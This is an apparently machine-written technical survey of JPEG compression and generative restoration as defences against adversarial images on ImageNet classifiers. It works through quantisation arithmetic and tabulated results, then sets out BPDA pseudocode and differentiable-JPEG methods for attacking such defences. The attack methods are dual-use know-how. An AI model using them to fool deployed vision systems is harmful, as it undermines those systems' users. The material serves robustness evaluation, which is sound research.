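# Compression and generative restoration as a defence against adversarial images, and how gradient-approximation attacks test it

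## Adversarial examples, attack budgets and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013. Researchers have since proposed many defences, and later attacks broke most of them.

One family of defences cleans the image before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. These defences compress the image to try to remove the hostile change along with other fine detail. A generative model, a neural network that has learned to produce realistic images, may then repair the damage from compression. Some designs also choose their settings at random to make the attacker's calculations harder. *(Compress and Restore)^N* (Ferrari, Becattini and colleagues, 2022) combines these ideas in a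 defence that compresses an image with JPEG at a random quality, restores it with a generative network, and repeats both steps N times. Whether such a defence works depends on how large a change the attacker may make and what the attacker knows, so both need exact definitions.

### Small changes and how to measure them

A classifier f takes an image x and returns a probability for each class; its answer is the class with the highest probability. A colour image is a list of brightness values, three per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The widely used Inception v3 network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so each image has 268,203 values. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.

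The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on an image x whose true class is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that f gives to the true class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

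An image x′ is an adversarial example for x if f gives it a class other than y and it lies within a distance ε of x, where ε is the perturbation budget. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, separate untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong class, from targeted attacks, which must produce a class the attacker chose beforehand. The difference matters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, because many of its thousand classes are similar. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ran targeted attacks on ImageNet because causing a classifier to mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman proves little.

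Measuring distance requires a norm, and most work on images uses one of two. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With a budget of 8/255, each value may move by at most 8 brightness levels, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and all 268,203 values may move at once. The budget is 0.0314 as a decimal, which papers print as 0.031. Ferrari and colleagues also test a looser budget of 16/255, printed as 0.062.

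Changes much smaller than eight levels can be enough to fool a classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed such results to the large number of values in an image. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of the brightness values, and every weight has size 0.001. If the attacker moves each value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, the contributions add up and the score shifts by about 8.4. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by about 0.02. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for tiny changes to accumulate in the same way.

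The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on it allows a large change in a few places if the rest of the image changes very little. Papers normalise this distance differently, so their figures may not be directly comparable. Carlini and Wagner report the plain distance on the 0-to-1 scale. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) divides it by the norm of the image. Athalye and colleagues at one point give a single budget as 0.05 in root-mean-square terms and as 0.01 in the "normalized" terms of the defence they were attacking.

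Ferrari and colleagues mix conventions too. They use ℓ2 thresholds of 0.005 and 0.01 for one attack and 5 and 10 for another. They describe the smaller pair as the norm divided by the total number of pixels, which is hard to take literally. For a 299 by 299 image, which has 89,401 pixels, a threshold of 0.005 would allow a norm of 447, while an all-black and an all-white image are only 518 apart. If the thresholds are root-mean-square values instead, 0.005 means a typical change of about 1.3 brightness levels, which is a far more plausible budget. ℓ2 figures from different papers are therefore rarely directly comparable.

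Neither norm covers everything a real attacker might do, such as rotating the picture or sticking a label on a road sign. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* but defend the norms, arguing that a system that fails against such limited attackers will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

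The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL(x, y), has one entry for every brightness value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The attacker computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network using backpropagation, the same procedure that computes the gradient with respect to the weights during training.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses this gradient once:

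x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

FGSM changes every value in the image by the full ε, increasing it where that raises the loss and decreasing it otherwise. If the loss were exactly linear, no other change within the ℓ∞ budget would raise it more. A real network's loss is not linear over a distance of ε, so a single large step can fail to find an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues warn against using FGSM as the only test of a defence, because its inventors designed it to be fast and to demonstrate linearity.

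Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π stands for projection, which pulls the result back inside the budget. Take a step of 2 levels, a budget of 8 and a value that starts at 120. After four upward steps the value stands at 128. A fifth would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the value turns round. (The name says descent because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

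Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at different points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The evidence does not rule out rare, isolated points with far higher losses, and it comes from networks whose gradients help the attack find higher losses.

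That condition matters a great deal for defences that transform the image. FGSM and PGD both have to choose a direction for hundreds of thousands of values at once, and they use the gradient to do so. The effects of random choices cancel out, as in the weighted sum above. An attacker can estimate the slope by running the classifier on many slightly altered images, as some query attacks do, but this takes a large number of runs. If a defence makes the gradient zero, noisy or wrong, PGD has no useful direction to follow, and the classifier's accuracy stays high even if adversarial examples remain within the budget. Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients.

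Two other attacks look for the smallest change that succeeds, rather than working within a fixed budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty, weighted by a constant c, that falls to zero once the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen wrong class. The attack searches for a suitable value of c. DeepFool approximates the classifier by a linear one, steps to the nearest class boundary in ℓ2 distance, and repeats until the label changes.

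### What the attacker knows

A threat model states the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows. Following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, Carlini and colleagues say the defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and should keep secret only something small and replaceable, like an encryption key.

For a randomised defence, the values it draws at test time can serve as that secret. The attacker may know that a JPEG quality factor comes from the range 20 to 60 but not which value the next image will get. Carlini and colleagues accept this as long as the defence draws a new value each time and the distribution is public. A random vector that the defender fixes once and adds to every output would not qualify, because an attacker could recover it by comparing the observed output with the expected one.

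| Setting | Classifier's weights | The defence | Distribution of its randomness | Actual draws | Queries to the defended system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known in full | known | hidden | unlimited, on the attacker's own copy |
| Grey-box | usually known | known in part | varies | hidden | usually allowed |
| Black-box | hidden | design may be known | may be known | hidden | allowed, or replaced by a substitute model |
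| Oblivious | known | not suspected | unknown | unknown | none while building the attack |

The literature uses these labels much less consistently than the table does. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, use "blackbox" for an attacker who can only observe the model's outputs. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, use it for an attacker who has the classifier's gradients but is unaware of the defence (the oblivious setting), as does *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022). *Gradient Similarity* (2018) calls this unaware attacker "grey-box", whereas Räber and colleagues use that term for an attacker who can run the defence forwards but cannot compute gradients through it. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, attribute the difficulty of comparing attacks to this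 lack of a formal account of attacker knowledge. Athalye and colleagues dropped the box terms and listed what an attacker might have, from the weights and the training data to the kind of output a query returns.

How much the attacker is assumed to know can decide the result. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined a network with an extra output class for adversarial images of handwritten digits. The network detected 98.5% of attacks by an oblivious attacker. When they attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 change to the image grew only from 2.05 to 2.26. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues called the oblivious test an "absolute bare-minimum" and discouraged researchers from citing the 2017 paper in support of it.

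The conditions Ferrari and colleagues state are demanding by this measure. Their white-box attackers have the parameters and gradients of the classifier and of every restoration network. Their black-box attackers have no gradients but can query the classifier with the defence in place.

### Cleaning the image or retraining the classifier

With a cleaning step g in front of the classifier f, the defended system computes f(g(x)). Ideally, g should leave ordinary images nearly unchanged, g(x) ≈ x, while removing or scrambling the attacker's perturbation. This design is attractive in practice because the classifier needs no retraining and the same g can be used with any image classifier.

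With g in place, the gradient of the loss has to pass backwards through f and then through g. When g is smooth, ordinary backpropagation is often enough to break the defence. When g contains a rounding step, as JPEG does, its derivative is zero or undefined, so PGD has no usable gradient. BPDA therefore substitutes a differentiable function for g in the backward pass. When g is random, Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws.

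Adversarial training, the main alternative, changes the classifier itself. An attack produces adversarial versions of the training images, and the network learns to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues define the goal as finding the weights that minimise the average loss when, for each image, an attacker has already chosen the perturbation that maximises the loss. PGD approximately solves the inner problem of choosing that perturbation. Their 2017 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed level, although they wholly or partly broke seven of the nine defences they studied. Adversarial training requires a new training run for every classifier and gives limited protection against kinds of perturbation left out of the training. Ferrari and colleagues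 acknowledge it as by far the most effective protection against white-box attacks, but leave it out of their comparison because it requires retraining.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the system classifies correctly. A cleaning step can lower it by removing detail that the classifier needs, so every claim of robustness should also report clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the system still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The measured value is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, since a better attack may find adversarial examples that the first one missed. For this reason, Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if the system classifies it correctly under all of them.

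The choice of test images also affects the figures. Ferrari and colleagues draw 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, that the undefended classifier already gets right, so clean accuracy without the defence is 100% by construction. They exclude misclassified images because an attack on one succeeds by definition and so doesn't test the defence. That reason is sound, but the selection also leaves the classifier's ordinary mistakes out of the figures.

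Suppose a classifier gets 780 of 1,000 random images right, close to the 78.0% that Athalye and colleagues report for Inception v3, and still gets 624 of those right after an attack. For the same attack and defence, robust accuracy is 80% on the images it originally got right and about 62% on the full set, give or take a few images that the cleaning step happens to correct. Selecting only correctly classified images may also favour those that the classifier recognises with some margin, which are harder to push over a class boundary. Räber and colleagues by default use all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, including those the classifier gets wrong, so part of any gap between their accuracy figures and those of Ferrari and colleagues comes from the choice of images.

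## How lossy compression removes small perturbations

JPEG is the simplest cleaning step in this family of defences. It was designed to make files smaller by discarding detail that people barely notice, and adversarial perturbations are also barely noticeable. JPEG is also fast. In *SHIELD*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) compressed 50,000 images on a desktop computer in under two minutes. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, took at least 14 times as long.

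### From pixels to coefficients and back

A JPEG encoder first converts an image's red, green and blue values into one brightness channel (luminance) and two colour channels (chrominance). It usually averages the colour channels over 2 by 2 pixel squares, because people see fine colour detail poorly. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and subtracts 128 from every value, so that mid-grey becomes zero.

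The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed wave patterns. The weights are called coefficients, and the JPEG standard from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines them as

S(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ s(x, y) cos((2x+1)uπ/16) cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

Here s(x, y) is the shifted value in column x and row y, both sums run from 0 to 7, and C is 1/√2 for an index of 0 and 1 otherwise. The indices u and v set how quickly the pattern varies across and down the block. S(0, 0) is eight times the block's average shifted value, and S(7, 7) is the coefficient of the finest pattern. The DCT itself loses no information, because the inverse formula recovers the block exactly, apart from rounding error.

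The loss comes in the next step, quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size from a quantisation table and rounds to the nearest whole number. It then stores these whole numbers using lossless coding. The decoder multiplies each number by the same step size, inverts the DCT, adds 128 and clips the result to the range 0 to 255. A JPEG defence encodes and decodes the image, then gives the decoded image to the classifier.

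The step sizes in the standard's example luminance table range from 10 to 121. The small ones mostly apply to slowly varying patterns and the large ones to fine patterns, to which the eye is less sensitive.

The quality factor scales the whole quantisation table. The usual rule, found in *jcparam.c* in the widely used JPEG library libjpeg-turbo, is to multiply every entry by 5000/Q percent for a quality Q below 50, and by 200 − 2Q percent from 50 upwards. The library rounds each result to a whole number between 1 and 255.

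| Quality factor | Scaling | Smallest entry (10) | First entry (16) | Largest entry (121) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | 20% | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| 75 | 50% | 5 | 8 | 61 |
| 60 | 80% | 8 | 13 | 97 |
| 40 | 125% | 13 | 20 | 151 |
| 20 | 250% | 25 | 40 | 255 |

Quality 75, the library's default, halves the values in the quantization table. According to the ITU, an image compressed with these halved values is usually almost indistinguishable from the original.

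### What rounding does to a small change

At quality 40, the step size for S(0, 0) is 20. Suppose this coefficient is 43 in the clean image. Dividing by 20 gives 2.15, which rounds to 2 and decodes to 40. If an attacker raises the coefficient to 47, the division gives 2.35, which also rounds to 2, so the decoded value is still 40.

Now suppose the clean coefficient is 47 and the attacker raises it to 51. The clean value still decodes to 40, but 51 divided by 20 is 2.55, which rounds to 3 and decodes to 60. JPEG turns a change of 4 into a change of 20. Because S(0, 0) is eight times the block's average, the attacker brightened the block by only half a level, but the classifier receives a block two and a half levels brighter than the decoded clean one.

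The effect of rounding depends on where the clean coefficient lies between two rounding boundaries. If coefficients are spread evenly, a shift of 4 crosses a boundary one time in five and changes the decoded value by 20, so the average shift after decoding is still 4. In this case, rounding concentrates the perturbation in fewer coefficients without weakening it on average.

Compression removes much more of a perturbation from coefficients near zero. In a typical photograph, most coefficients for fine patterns are close to zero, and their step sizes are large. With a step of 151, every coefficient between −75 and 75 decodes to zero, so a modest change to a small coefficient disappears, along with any real detail the coefficient carried.

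In *Feature Distillation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) avoided the boundary crossings by quantising each image twice with the same step sizes, once before the attack, as a camera might, and again before classification. After the first pass, every clean coefficient sits exactly midway between two boundaries, so the second pass erases any change smaller than half a step. They tested this on 100 images with six attacks that took no account of the defence. Average accuracy on the attacked images was 91% with both passes and 56% with the second pass alone, which suggests that boundary crossings greatly reduce accuracy. However, the two-pass version works only if the defender handles the image before the attacker does, so it can't protect a service that accepts images from strangers.

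### Random noise and designed patterns

Random changes also mostly cancel in a DCT coefficient, as in the earlier weighted sum. Suppose each of the 64 values in one channel of a block moves up or down by 8 levels at random. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of those values, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so the shift in any coefficient has a standard deviation of 8.

An attacker with the same budget can shift a chosen coefficient much further. Raising all 64 pixel values by 8 raises S(0, 0) by 64. For any other coefficient, the attacker gives each pixel's change the same sign as the coefficient's wave pattern at that pixel, which shifts the coefficient by between 53 and 64. According to Liu and colleagues, a change of at most ε per pixel moves any coefficient by at most 8ε.

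The random and the designed change have the same energy, a sum of squares of 64 × 8² = 4,096, which the DCT preserves. Random noise spreads this energy over all 64 coefficients, shifting each by about 8, while the designed pattern puts all of it into one. At quality 40, a shift of 8 is less than half a quantization step for all but a handful of luminance coefficients, so rounding often removes it. A shift of 64 in S(0, 0) moves the decoded value by three or four steps.

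Colour conversion widens the difference. Luminance is a weighted average of red, green and blue, so independent changes of 8 levels in the three colours partly cancel and typically shift luminance by about 5 levels. If the attacker changes all three in the same direction, luminance shifts by the full 8.

To guarantee that JPEG removes a perturbation, the quantisation step must exceed 16ε, because the perturbation can shift a coefficient by up to 8ε and even a clean coefficient midway between two boundaries is only half a step from each. Liu and colleagues tested this with FGSM at budgets from about 1.3 to 3.8 brightness levels, and the predicted step sizes agreed closely with those at which accuracy on attacked images reached 100%. For the common budget of 8/255, the step would have to exceed 128 for every coefficient. The smallest entry in the standard luminance table exceeds 128 only at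 a quality factor of 3 or below, where little of the picture is left. At ordinary settings, JPEG can therefore defeat many perturbations, but a better-designed one might survive.

Researchers disagree about which frequencies existing attacks change. Das and colleagues argue that attacks are designed without regard to an image's frequency content and so tend to add fine detail, which JPEG discards. Liu and colleagues measured FGSM perturbations and found them spread almost randomly over all 64 JPEG frequencies. An even spread would fit JPEG's mixed results as a defence, since JPEG rounds high frequencies in large steps, which remove much of the fine part of a perturbation, and low frequencies in small steps, which let more of the slowly varying part through.

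### Early tests against an attacker unaware of the defence

The early experiments mostly used oblivious attacks. Their results show what compression does to a fixed perturbation, but they are little help in judging the defence against an attacker who plans for compression.

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) observed in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* that most image classifiers learn from photographs stored as JPEGs. An adversarial perturbation will probably take an image outside the set of images that JPEG can produce, and recompression might bring it back. They used FGSM to attack the OverFeat network on the ImageNet validation set, then compressed the adversarial images at quality 75. The network's accuracy on the clean images was 58%.

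| FGSM budget (brightness levels) | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after the attack and JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG compression recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget and about 16% at the largest. This pattern is consistent with how JPEG rounds coefficients. At quality 75, the smallest luminance quantization steps are 5 to 8, so a typical coefficient shift of 1 is well below half a step, while a shift of 5 or 10 is large enough to cross a rounding boundary.

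Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well as JPEG. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them randomly among the pixels and added them back to the attacked image. At the smallest perturbation budget, accuracy fell to 7%, below the 23% with no defence. Noise with the same overall statistics therefore does not reproduce JPEG's benefit, which depends on how its changes relate to the image. They concluded that JPEG was "far from a solution", because even their largest perturbations were barely visible.

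*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared JPEG at quality 75 with four other transformations in front of a ResNet-50 classifier. Cropping averaged the predictions over 30 random crops, and bit-depth reduction cut each brightness value to 3 bits. Total variance minimisation kept a random selection of pixels and rebuilt the smoothest image consistent with them. Image quilting replaced every small patch with a similar one from a library of clean images. The classifier, trained on ordinary images, had a clean accuracy of 76%. Under oblivious attacks, it classified 40–60% of images correctly with cropping and 30–40% with total variance minimisation or quilting.

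Retraining the classifier on transformed images made all five defences much more effective against those same adversarial images. Guo and colleagues then generated new attacks against the retrained classifiers, again without accounting for the transformation. JPEG and bit reduction were weak against these attacks, but the other three defences kept accuracy as high as 50%. Guo and colleagues attributed much of the difference to randomness, since JPEG always gives the same output for the same input. Despite this randomness, Athalye and colleagues soon reduced accuracy under the best of the three defences to 0% with an attack adapted to it.

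JPEG2000, a later standard, replaces the DCT on separate blocks with a wavelet transform, which avoids visible block edges. Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, compared the two formats on 1,000 ImageNet images with the Inception v3 network. JPEG2000 did clearly better at the strongest compression their software allowed. Under FGSM with a budget of 5 levels, accuracy was 22% without compression, 48% with JPEG and 63% with JPEG2000. But the JPEG2000 files were about half the size of the JPEG files, so the two formats also differed in how much they compressed the images.

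When Aydemir and colleagues instead matched the two formats by compression error, meaning how much each changed the attacked image, neither was consistently better. JPEG2000 did better in nine of sixteen comparisons, JPEG in six, and one was a tie. The size of the error mattered more than the format. Against an iterated version of FGSM with a budget of 15 levels, a typical compression error of about 7 levels per value left accuracy at 3–5%. An error of about 10 levels raised it to 16–23%, and one of about 14 levels to 43–45%. Removing the perturbation therefore required compression to change the image roughly as much as the attack had.

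### What stronger compression costs

That damage also affects clean images. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, call this a major limitation of compression defences, because strong compression lowers clean accuracy and weak compression often leaves the perturbation in place. Das and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements, using a ResNet-v2 50 classifier on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The iterative FGSM in the table repeats the FGSM step several times, much as PGD does. Both versions of FGSM have a budget of 4 levels.

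| Defence | No attack | Carlini-Wagner | Iterative FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 18.4% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.2% | 73.9% | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 73.0% | 72.5% | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| JPEG, quality 40 | 71.5% | 71.0% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.1% | 69.6% | 62.5% | 53.5% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% |
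| SHIELD | 72.1% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 59.3% |

Lowering the quality from 100 to 20 reduces clean accuracy by 7 points but raises accuracy by 10 points against iterative FGSM and 12 against FGSM. Lowering it from 30 to 20 reduces clean accuracy by more than 2 points without improving accuracy against the iterative attack.

In the Carlini-Wagner column, by contrast, even quality 100 restores nearly all the lost accuracy. Das and colleagues ran this minimum-change attack without requiring any margin beyond the class boundary. The resulting ℓ2 change was about 24 times smaller than that of FGSM with its 4-level budget, or typically about a sixth of a brightness level. A JPEG encoder takes whole-number brightness values, so rounding the image to those values would erase much of such a change before compression began. The claim that compression removes up to 98% of attacks comes from a similar case,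 the DeepFool attack against JPEG at quality 100. This result shows how fragile minimal perturbations are, but it is weak evidence that compression stops attacks that can change the image more than the minimum needed. Guo and colleagues had avoided this problem by scaling up the Carlini-Wagner perturbations before testing their defences.

The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the classifier. At quality 50, Das and colleagues lost about 3 points with their ResNet, while Liu and colleagues lost about 8 with MobileNet, a smaller network. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to the standard quantization table, which discards fine detail because people hardly see it, though a network trained on high-quality images may rely on it. They designed a flatter table, with a step of 20 for the 15 frequencies that vary most across clean images and a step of 30 for the other 49. Used in a single pass,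 it lowered clean accuracy by only 1 point and gave the 56% average under oblivious attacks mentioned above. JPEG at quality 90, which lowered clean accuracy by about as much, averaged 21%.

SHIELD keeps the standard JPEG quantization tables and adapts the classifier to them. Das and colleagues retrained the ResNet on compressed images, with one version for each of the qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80. At test time, SHIELD compresses each 8 by 8 block at one of those qualities, chosen at random, and the four networks vote on the image's class. On clean images, SHIELD is about as accurate as plain JPEG at quality 50, but its accuracy is 4 points higher against iterative FGSM and 9 points higher against FGSM.

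The retraining probably accounts for most of that gain. Das and colleagues also tested an ensemble of eight retrained networks, each voting on an image compressed at its own fixed quality. Without any random blocks, this ensemble reached 73.5% on clean images and 59.9% under FGSM, slightly better than SHIELD on both, but it required twice as much computation. The random blocks were meant to stop an attacker from predicting the compression, which an oblivious attacker never tries to do. Shin and Song had already developed an attack that predicted ordinary JPEG compression by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation and optimising the perturbation over several quality factors at once. Das and colleagues described that attack but did not test SHIELD against it.

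## How BPDA finds a gradient through compression

Even an attacker who knows that images are JPEG-compressed before classification cannot apply PGD directly, because JPEG's rounding step has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) for such cases in 2018. It runs the real defence in the forward pass and replaces only the defence's derivative in the backward pass.

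### Why rounding stops PGD

With a cleaning step g in front of the classifier f, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), taken at z = g(x)

The right-hand factor is the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image z, which ordinary backpropagation computes. J(x) is the Jacobian of g, a table of how fast each output value of g changes with each input value.

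In JPEG, every output pixel depends on the input pixels only through rounded values. The graph of a rounding function is a staircase, with zero slope on each step and no defined slope at the jumps. J(x) is therefore zero almost everywhere, and so is its product with the classifier's gradient, however large that gradient is. The sign of zero is zero, so a PGD update leaves the image unchanged. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, in which case it also ends there, and the attacker has added only random noise, which JPEG often removes.

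*MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on photographs of faces. With ordinary rounding, the gradient at the input was exactly zero at JPEG qualities 50, 75 and 90. Replacing the derivative of the rounding step with 1 raised the gradient's norm to between about 10⁴ and 10⁹.

### Borrowing the slope of the identity

The simplest form of BPDA starts from the defender's own goal that g(x) ≈ x. If cleaning barely changes the image, Athalye and colleagues argue, the attacker can treat the derivative of g as that of the identity function, which is 1. The Jacobian then drops out:

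∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), taken at z = g(x)

The attacker cleans the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. Researchers already used this method, called the straight-through estimator, to train neural networks with discrete steps. *Stochastic Security* (2020) considers the identity a reasonable approximation for any defence that tries to remove the adversarial signal while preserving the image's main features.

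The argument has a gap, because two functions can have similar values and very different slopes. With a rounding step of 20, the staircase stays within 10 of the diagonal, yet its slope is 0 and the diagonal's is 1. The identity does match the staircase's average slope, since the output rises by 20 for every 20 units of input. Each BPDA gradient is therefore somewhat wrong. Athalye and colleagues found that the errors average out over many steps, though the attack often needs more steps than it would with a true gradient.

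The DCT coefficient of 47 from the earlier example has a rounding step of 20. Suppose the classifier's loss rises with the decoded value. The attacker moves the coefficient one unit at a time.

| BPDA step | Coefficient | Divided by 20 | Decoded value | True slope | Slope BPDA uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 47 | 2.35 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 48 | 2.40 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 49 | 2.45 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
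| 3 | 50 | 2.50 | 40 or 60 | undefined | 1 |
| 4 | 51 | 2.55 | 60 | 0 | 1 |

PGD with the true gradient would never move the coefficient from 47. BPDA takes the classifier's gradient at the decoded value of 40. This gradient shows that a higher value would raise the loss, so BPDA moves the coefficient up. The decoded value stays at 40 for the first two steps, but has jumped to 60 by the time the coefficient reaches 51. (At 50 the division gives a tie, which programs round in different ways.) In a real attack, the attacker moves the coefficient by changing the block's pixels.

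The example favours the attacker because 47 is close to a boundary. A coefficient of 31 also decodes to 40 and has the same slope of 1 under the identity, but it would have to rise by 19 to reach the next boundary. Part of the perturbation therefore goes into coefficients that never cross a boundary. The jump can also overshoot, because the classifier's gradient at 40 may poorly predict its loss at 60. Both errors grow with the size of the rounding step.

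### The general method

BPDA does not depend on the identity. The attacker may use any differentiable function h that behaves enough like g, and the rest of the attack is ordinary PGD:

```
x' = x + random start inside the budget
repeat for the chosen number of steps:
    z  = g(x')                        # real defence, forwards
    v  = gradient of L(f(z), y) with respect to z
    d  = (Jacobian of h at x')ᵀ · v   # stand-in, backwards
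    x' = Π(x' + α · sign(d))          # step, then back inside the budget
return x'
```

If h is the identity, d equals v. The stand-in can also replace a single layer in the middle of a network, and it can help with a layer that is differentiable but gives a poor gradient. The attack takes little programming because *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) provides a wrapper that accepts any defence and any stand-in, and one line of code sets up the identity version.

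Running the real defence forwards, in the line z = g(x′), matters as much as the stand-in. If the attacker used the identity in both directions, the attack would reduce to an oblivious attack on the bare classifier. In the example, the attacker would see the loss rise smoothly as the input value went from 47 to 49 and might stop there, although the defended classifier would still receive 40. When the real defence runs forwards, each gradient is computed at the image the classifier receives, so the attacker keeps pushing until that image changes.

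Athalye and colleagues found that an attack using the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes failed completely against PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model. Against thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each brightness value into a row of zeros and ones, this attack was many times less effective than one using the stand-in on the backward pass alone.

### Three routes through JPEG

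The identity is the simplest stand-in for JPEG, because the attacker only needs to be able to run the compressor. It also gives much the same gradient as using the identity only for the rounding and differentiating every other step exactly. In the second method's backward pass, the inverse DCT cancels the DCT, the multiplication by the step size cancels the division, and the two colour conversions cancel each other. This leaves the identity, except that the colour part of the gradient is averaged over 2 by 2 squares and vanishes wherever the decoder clips a pixel.

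A second option is to train a network h to imitate the defence. The attacker runs g on many images, adjusts the weights of h until h(x) is close to g(x), and backpropagates through h. This can help when the defence changes the image too much for the identity function to approximate it. But h can match the output of g closely and still not give a useful gradient. A network that copied JPEG perfectly would also copy its flat steps, where the gradient is zero, so h is useful only because it smooths those steps. Trained approximations also worked poorly against BaRT, a defence that chains many random transformations.

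Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, took a third route and built a differentiable version of JPEG itself. They kept the colour conversion, the averaging of the colour channels and the DCT, which are all differentiable, and replaced the rounding function with

round(c) + (c − round(c))³

where c is the coefficient after division by its step size. The added cube is never larger than 0.125, so the output stays within an eighth of a rounding step of the real one. The slope is 3(c − round(c))², which is zero at the centre of a step and reaches 0.75 at a boundary. For the coefficient of 47, c is 2.35 and the slope is about 0.37. For a coefficient of 40, c is exactly 2 and the slope is zero.

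Unlike the identity, this function gives more weight to coefficients that a small change could move across a boundary, but the weight doesn't depend on which boundary is near. The coefficient of 31 has a slope of about 0.61 because it lies just above the boundary at 30, even if the attacker needs to raise it, away from that boundary.

Shin and Song used their approximation in both the forward and backward passes while building the attack, so their method is not strictly BPDA. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) does the same with their rounding formula and notes that this differs from BPDA. The approach works when the approximation is close to the real codec. *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018) used a cruder approximation of JPEG, which barely changed the attack's success. Against the strongest compression tested,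 untargeted attacks succeeded 45% of the time instead of 43%, and targeted attacks stayed at zero.

To test their version, Shin and Song attacked a ResNet-50 classifier on 1,000 ImageNet images and then compressed the results with a real JPEG encoder. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after ten steps of iterative FGSM with a budget of 3 brightness levels.

| Gradient computed through | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
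|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Bare classifier (oblivious) | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| Differentiable JPEG, quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| All four settings together | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

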